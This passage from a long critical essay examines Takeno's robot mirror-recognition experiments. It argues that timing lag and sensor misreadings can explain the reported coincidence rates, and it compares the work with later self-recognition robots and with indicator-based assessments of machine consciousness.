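The names also changed meaning between experiments. In the e-puck's mirror experiments, "pain" meant a collision, and in the Khepera it meant a fault in wheel speed. In Akimoto and Takeno's experiment with colours, when the robot was slow to settle on a label for black, it registered a very unpleasant state and turned on a light marked "pain". They called this "pain of the heart", as opposed to the bodily pain of a collision.

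Functionalist philosophers hold that a state is pain if it plays the right part in a creature's life, whatever the creature is made of. Someone could defend the label "pain" on these grounds, since the robot's pain does make it withdraw from what caused it. But human pain does far more. It distracts people, competes with their other wishes and teaches them what to avoid, so that a child who has burned her hand is careful near the stove the next day.

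Komatsu and Takeno claimed that the e-puck avoided disturbances "consciously" because they had added feelings, but they conceded that it did not change its behaviour until it met one. It could evidently hit the mirror, back away and hit it again, much as a robot vacuum cleaner with a switch in its bumper does.

"Solitude" is an especially strange label in a mirror experiment. The module responded when the robot lost sight of its own reflection, as if the reflection had been company, but a person who knows the reflection is her own is alone whether or not she can see it.

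### Why the rate rose from 70% to 95%

Komatsu and Takeno wrote that the mirror experiments succeeded again "thanks to the functions of emotion and feelings". This could be true. A robot that backs away after a collision and returns when it has strayed too far will spend more of its time where its sensors work well. But the group had changed the robot and the network together, and they give results for only two of the four possible combinations:

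| | Three modules | Six modules |
|---|---|---|
| Khepera II | about 70% | not given |
| e-puck | not given | about 95% |

The extra 25 points might have come from the new modules, better infrared sensors, smoother motors, a change in how often the robot switched movements, or some combination of these. Komatsu and Takeno could have narrowed down the cause by switching off the four feeling modules and testing the e-puck at the mirror again.

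One of their results counts against the emotional explanation. If feelings helped a robot to imitate, two robots with them should have imitated each other better than the original pair. Their rate was 49%, compared with about 50% for the original pair. The improvement appeared only with partners that moved when the self robot moved, which suggests that the new robot was just better at detecting a match that was already there.

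The rise also suggests that most of the original 30-point shortfall came from things the group could change, not from interference that no robot can avoid.

### What delay alone can do to the score

A simple calculation illustrates how far timing could explain all of these results. It uses invented numbers and does not come from Takeno's papers.

Suppose a robot has three movements, and at each step it has a 20% chance of switching to one of the other two. Its partner copies it perfectly but late. If the partner is one step late, the two agree unless the robot has just switched, which makes 80%. If it is two steps late, they agree when the robot has not switched at either step (64%) or has switched and gone straight back (2%), which makes 66%. In general:

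```
agreement = 1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − 1.5s)^d

s = the chance that the robot switches at each step
d = the number of steps by which the partner lags
```

With s = 0.2, agreement is 100% with no lag, 80% at a lag of one step, 66% at two and 56% at three. At longer lags it falls towards the chance level of a third. Differences in lag alone can therefore rank a mirror image first, a quick follower second and a slow follower last.

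The formula assumes that the robot is equally likely to switch at every step and equally likely to make any movement, and that its partner never makes a mistake. It also assumes that the robot reads both movements correctly and does not react to its partner. That last assumption is false for Takeno's robots, which were imitating their partners all the time, so the formula can show only what is possible.

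The robots also misread things. Suppose the self robot mistakes its partner's movement for one of the other two in 30% of steps for the Khepera II and 5% for the e-puck. These figures bring the calculated scores for the mirror down to the reported ones. Some guesses about lag then give the rest:

| Robot | Partner | Assumed lag in steps | Calculated rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khepera II | Mirror image | 0 | 70% | about 70% |
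| Khepera II | Controlled robot | 1 | 59% | about 60% |
| Khepera II | Other robot | 2 | 51% | about 50% |
| e-puck | Mirror image | 0 | 95% | about 95% |
| e-puck | Controlled robot | 1 | 77% | about 76% |
| e-puck | Other robot | 4 | 48% | about 49% |
| e-puck | Controlled robot, delayed | 9 | 36% | about 36% |

The close match is not evidence that these were the real lags, because the table has as many guesses as results, and with that many guesses one can fit almost any results. But the calculation does not depend on who controls the partner, whether the partner has a conscious system, or whether the self robot has a self, so the published rates can be explained without any of these.

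The calculation also suggests that a mimic would need to improve only a little to fool the first robot. On these assumptions, cutting its lag from two steps to one would take it from 51% to 59%, just short of the threshold.

### The obedient robot that scored below a stranger

The delayed robot is the most informative part of the 2010 study because it separates the effect of following commands from the effect of timing. It carried out the self robot's commands and had no conscious system of its own, so under the first step of the 2008 argument it was as much a part of the self as the ordinary controlled robot. Yet it scored 36%, while a robot that took no commands from the self robot scored 49%.

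This order makes sense if the coincidence rate measures timing, because the independent robot was watching its partner and responding fairly soon, while the delayed robot was still carrying out old commands. If the rate measured what belongs to the self, the order should be reversed.

Takeno could accept this and say that a limb which responds too late no longer feels like one's own, which may well be true of people. But then obeying commands is not enough to make something part of the self, and the first step of the 2008 argument is false. If he keeps that step, the self robot has failed to recognise part of its own body and has ranked it below a separate robot.

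Komatsu and Takeno leaned towards the first answer. They compared the graphs for the two controlled robots and found the point where the delayed robot's rate fell below the other's. From then on, they wrote, the self robot had to stop regarding its partner as part of itself and began to treat it as another. But the two graphs came from separate experiments, and Komatsu and Takeno do not describe any way the robot could have compared them.

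They wrote that they had "not yet drawn any conclusions about this evaluation" and that further study was necessary. In their abstract, they called the delay an important factor in how they evaluated the robot's ability to tell itself from others.

They report only one delay and do not say how long it was. A fuller experiment would have lengthened the delay gradually until the controlled robot responded as late as the independent one. If the two robots then scored the same, the cable would have made no difference and timing would explain the result. If the controlled robot still scored higher, timing would not fully explain the result, and a theory of the self might account for the rest.

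## Later claims and later standards of evidence, 2010–2026

In the same year as the e-puck study, Akimoto and Takeno studied a different ability, called awareness of the unknown. Their colour-naming robot was slow with black, which it had not learned, and they treated this slowness as a sign that it had met something new. They hoped that a robot with this ability could keep accumulating experiences by itself.

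This idea was promising because the robot used information about the state of its own network as well as its surroundings, but the evidence for it is thin. The gap between black and the familiar colours could be as small as one cycle. Black also reflects very little light, and a weak signal might have slowed the network. An unlearned bright colour, such as yellow, would have been a better test.

### The books of 2012 and 2022

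The publisher of Takeno's 2012 book, *Creation of a Conscious Robot*, went much further, promising machines that would have their own feelings and behave according to their own consciousness. In the book's chapter on the robot, *New Architecture of Robot Consciousness and the Robot Mind*, Takeno wrote that mirror image cognition is considered the source of self-consciousness. Gallup had put the self-concept before mirror image cognition. Takeno's order also makes it hard to explain how people born blind become self-conscious.

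Five professors endorsed the book, but at least two of them had ties to Takeno, so their praise, though it may be sincere, is not independent review. Juergen Manner of Karlsruhe had written a paper with him on MoNAD structures in the human brain a year earlier. Alexei Samsonovich represented Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures, a society of which Takeno was a founding member.

The second edition came out in 2022, after Takeno had left Meiji University to head the Heuristics Science Research Institute. It keeps the chapter on the "physical demonstration" of mirror image cognition. "Further Developments" replaces the chapter "Observations on Self-awareness", and the new topics include robots that know the unknown, "Pavlovian robots" and a model of multiple personality disorder. The publisher's description does not mention any new mirror experiment.

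### "Something special"

In 2008, Takeno wrote that the mirror image "can in fact be considered a 'self'", and his program classified it as the self. In his 2018 statement for Meiji University, he said instead that a robot perceives its reflection as another because the reflection is not connected to its body, and that it "will never change this perception". His group had therefore added a program that treats the image as special information when the robot cannot distinguish its own movement from the image's. As a result, the robot judged its image to be "something special although it still recognized it as others".

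The robot now classifies its reflection as "other" instead of "self", although the reversal is only partial because Takeno had already called the mirror image a special "other" in 2008. The new version makes more sense in one way, because a reflection isn't part of the robot's body, but it is further from mirror self-recognition. A man whose identical twin copied his every movement would also find the twin special, but he would still know that the twin was someone else. To recognise itself, the robot would need a third category, "an image of me", which neither version includes.

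The 2018 statement also weakens two of Takeno's earlier positions. He had wanted to explain how children come to recognise their reflection, but a robot whose perception never changes cannot show how this happens. If the group wrote a program to mark matching movement as special, the group made that judgement itself, much as an engineer would in the approach Takeno rejected.

Takeno now based self-awareness on self-reference, in which a higher-level function of the program receives information about what a lower-level function is doing. He claimed that this could explain most functions of the human brain, including emotion and creativity. But this kind of self-reference is common in software. For example, an operating system does something similar when it detects that a program has stopped responding.

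### The figures change again

In 2021 Takeno was the guest on a research podcast from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The transcript in *Roboter werden bald ein Bewusstsein besitzen* ("Robots will soon have consciousness"; Wendland, Lahn and Vetter, 2021) includes his account of how he got the idea for the experiment. He and his family were looking for a restaurant in Freiburg on a dark, rainy evening when he saw another Asian family approaching quickly from the right. He then realised that he was seeing his own family's silhouettes in unlit shop windows. A silhouette has no distinctive features, so he concluded that movement must be the key to recognising oneself.

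The story is a good example of contingency, and explaining it requires no theory of consciousness. Takeno first took the figures for strangers and then changed his mind, a step that is missing from the 2018 account of the robot.

He went on to describe the experiment with three e-pucks, but the figures he gave are not the ones Komatsu and Takeno had published for that robot:

| Account | Robot | Mirror image | Controlled robot | Other robot |
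|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeno, 2008 | Khepera II | about 70% | about 60% | about 50% |
| Komatsu and Takeno, 2010 | e-puck | about 95% | about 76% | about 49% |
| Takeno, 2021 | e-puck | about 75% | about 60% | about 50% |

The 2021 figures could come from an unpublished set of experiments. More likely, Takeno was describing the newer robots while remembering the older results. Either way, the figures should not count as a third confirmation.

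He also described the 75% as the rate at which the robot recognised the reflected image as its own. This repeats the confusion between agreement and recognition in the Discovery News article. Translation may partly explain the confusion, because Wendland and colleagues give most of his answers in German, spoken by a voice actor.

Takeno's conclusion was more cautious than in 2008. He concluded that the result "possibly" indicated that the mirror image was part of the robot's self, and he hypothesized that people experience their reflections in a similar way. But he still believed he had given the world's first physical explanation of how people decide that a reflection is their own. Despite the episode's title, he told Wendland that he could not estimate how long it would be before self-conscious AI existed.

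### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Searches in English and Japanese found no independent replication of the mirror experiments, no released code or data, and no independent review of either book. Takeno's own group ran the 2010 repeat. Shoubaky and Sharari came closest to an outside replication with a nearly identical system, but they reported no coincidence rates to compare with Takeno's.

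The lack of a replication does not mean the result is wrong. Few people work on robots at mirrors, and journals rarely reward repeating a simple experiment. However, both robots were commercial products, so another laboratory could have repeated the work cheaply if the group had released its program. Without the code, a new team would have to guess the details Takeno left out of his papers.

### What later robots had to do

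Hoffmann and colleagues gave a small humanoid robot called Nao something closer to the mark test. The robot had to do three things:

1. **Learn its face.** It used 800 images of its reflection to learn how its face looks at different head angles.
2. **Find the mark.** It compared the face it saw with the face it predicted, and looked for a large mismatch. It also had to allow for parts that always vary, such as the eyes, because otherwise it picked out many unmarked areas as well.
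3. **Reach for it.** It moved its arm towards the mark, using positions it had learned while the experimenters guided its head and arm by hand.

The experimenters used sticky notes of different sizes and colours as marks and moved them after each reach. They repeated the test on a second Nao with a very different face, after training it again. They showed examples of successful reaches but gave no success rate for the real robots.

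Takeno's robot did not have to do any of this, but Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the Nao could already identify itself in the mirror, which is the step Takeno was trying to explain. A robot that did both would be more impressive than Takeno's robot or the Nao.

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, addressed the step that the Nao skipped. They tested a larger robot, TIAGo, with a mirror, with another robot and with a person. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, TIAGo learned to predict what it would sense when it moved, and recognised itself by accumulating evidence that its predictions were right.

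In the test with three identical robots at one mirror, each robot first learns, in a training stage, how its own arm movements relate to what it sees, according to BrainCog's *Mirror Test*, the documentation for the released code. Unlike Takeno's mirror condition, this test would catch a robot that judged everything to be itself, because that robot would claim all three reflections. If all three robots guessed, they would all be right one time in 27.

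Takeno's scoring method might have done well in this test. If each robot chose among three movements at random, a robot that misread its own reflection as often as the Khepera did would still score about 70% agreement with it, and only about 33% with each of the other reflections. But the infrared sensors could hardly have separated three images in one mirror.

The researchers differ in what they claim. Hoffmann and colleagues call mirror self-recognition a "relatively low-level milestone" in the development of self-knowledge, and admit that they engineered some of the steps. They hope to learn about the basic sense of having a body, and do not claim that the Nao is conscious. *Toward Robot Self-Consciousness (II)* (Zeng, Zhao and Bai, 2018), which introduced the three-robot test, has a more ambitious title but describes the science of self-consciousness as still at a preliminary stage. *Brain-Cog*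 (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) claims only a "preliminary ability" to perceive and understand oneself and others.

### Looking inside the machine

In Robohub's *robot know thyself*, Winfield doubted that anyone could invent a universal test for self-awareness, because self-aware systems might range from minimal to sentient. An alternative is to examine how a machine works. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. Their 2025 follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, uses such indicators to adjust confidence that a system is conscious, without setting a threshold that a system must meet.

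In one respect this supports Takeno, who had answered Haikonen by arguing that a robot's architecture matters more than its behaviour. But the theories behind the indicators come mostly from experiments on people and animals, and Takeno derived his criterion from a definition of his own. Six of the indicators are especially relevant to his robots:

| Indicator | Does a MoNAD system have it? |
|---|---|
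| Recurrence: perception feeds information back into itself | Yes, each module has two feedback loops |
| Organised perception: a coherent scene | No, only labels for simple inputs |
| Global broadcast: information becomes available to every module | Partly, since the top module collects results and sends instructions down |
| Monitoring: distinguishing reliable perceptions from noise | Perhaps a very simple form in the colour robot |
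| Smooth coding: similar perceptions have similar codes | Apparently not |
| Embodiment: a model of how one's actions change what one senses | Partly, since the module uses its last motor command to interpret its sensors |

Other indicators, such as a model of one's own attention, have no counterpart in the published designs.

Recurrence is the indicator the MoNAD most clearly meets, but an ordinary autopilot has it too. If almost every controller has feedback, conscious or not, finding it in one barely changes the odds that it is conscious. In the theory behind this indicator, feedback also has a particular job, helping the brain organise what it sees into a scene, whereas the MoNAD's loops carried a few bits about one partner's movement.

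The mirror robot did badly on monitoring because it counted its own misreadings as real differences between itself and its partner. A robot that could detect when its sensors were unreliable would have given those readings less weight. The colour robot may have done better, if its slow settling reflected more than a weak signal.

Shoubaky and Sharari's codes for pain illustrate the problem with smooth coding. "A little pain" is 100 and "pain" is 011, so the two labels differ in every bit, as do "no pain" (000) and "lots of pain" (111). The codes don't reflect that, in people, mild pain feels more like moderate pain than no pain feels like agony.

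Embodiment is the most interesting indicator because it is close to what the mirror experiment was about. The Yale robot and the three identical robots satisfy it better than Takeno's robot does, because they learned the effects of their movements by moving, while his apparently learned to allow for its own movements from a programmer's examples. They also did this without using MoNADs.

### If no computation is enough

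Butlin, Long and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs it. Many philosophers and scientists disagree. Two of them, Thomas Fuchs and Christof Koch, were guests on the same podcast series as Takeno, and their episode titles summarise their objections. Fuchs's was "No consciousness without life", and Koch's described consciousness as "a causal power and not a clever programming hack".

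The philosopher John Searle similarly observed that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anything wet. Koch supports integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not on the program it runs. On this view, even the MoNAD's recurrence might not count, because its loops are in the software, while the robot's processor carries out ordinary instructions one after another. A machine with physical feedback between its parts might be conscious, but a description of its program would not show whether it was.

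A different argument starts from the fact that a living body has to keep itself from falling apart. Some philosophers think feelings began as a way of doing this. A Khepera with a flat battery, however, works as before once someone recharges it. Its "pain" module responds to collisions, but the robot is not alive, so a collision cannot threaten its life.

Defenders of computation have a strong reply in a thought experiment where surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. She would go on talking about her toothache as before, and it is hard to say at which chip the pain would stop. This makes it unwise to rule out conscious machines. But the argument assumes chips that do everything her neurons do, so it gives little support to claims about the MoNAD, which does almost none of it.

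Takeno told Wendland that consciousness arises from communication between neurons in the brain and neurons in the body, but also that the robot's self is a symbol generated by a program, which anyone can inspect. The robot could be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness and the MoNAD performs the right computation. The mirror experiments cannot test whether computation is enough, and they offer very little evidence that the MoNAD performs the right computation, because much simpler programs can produce the same result.
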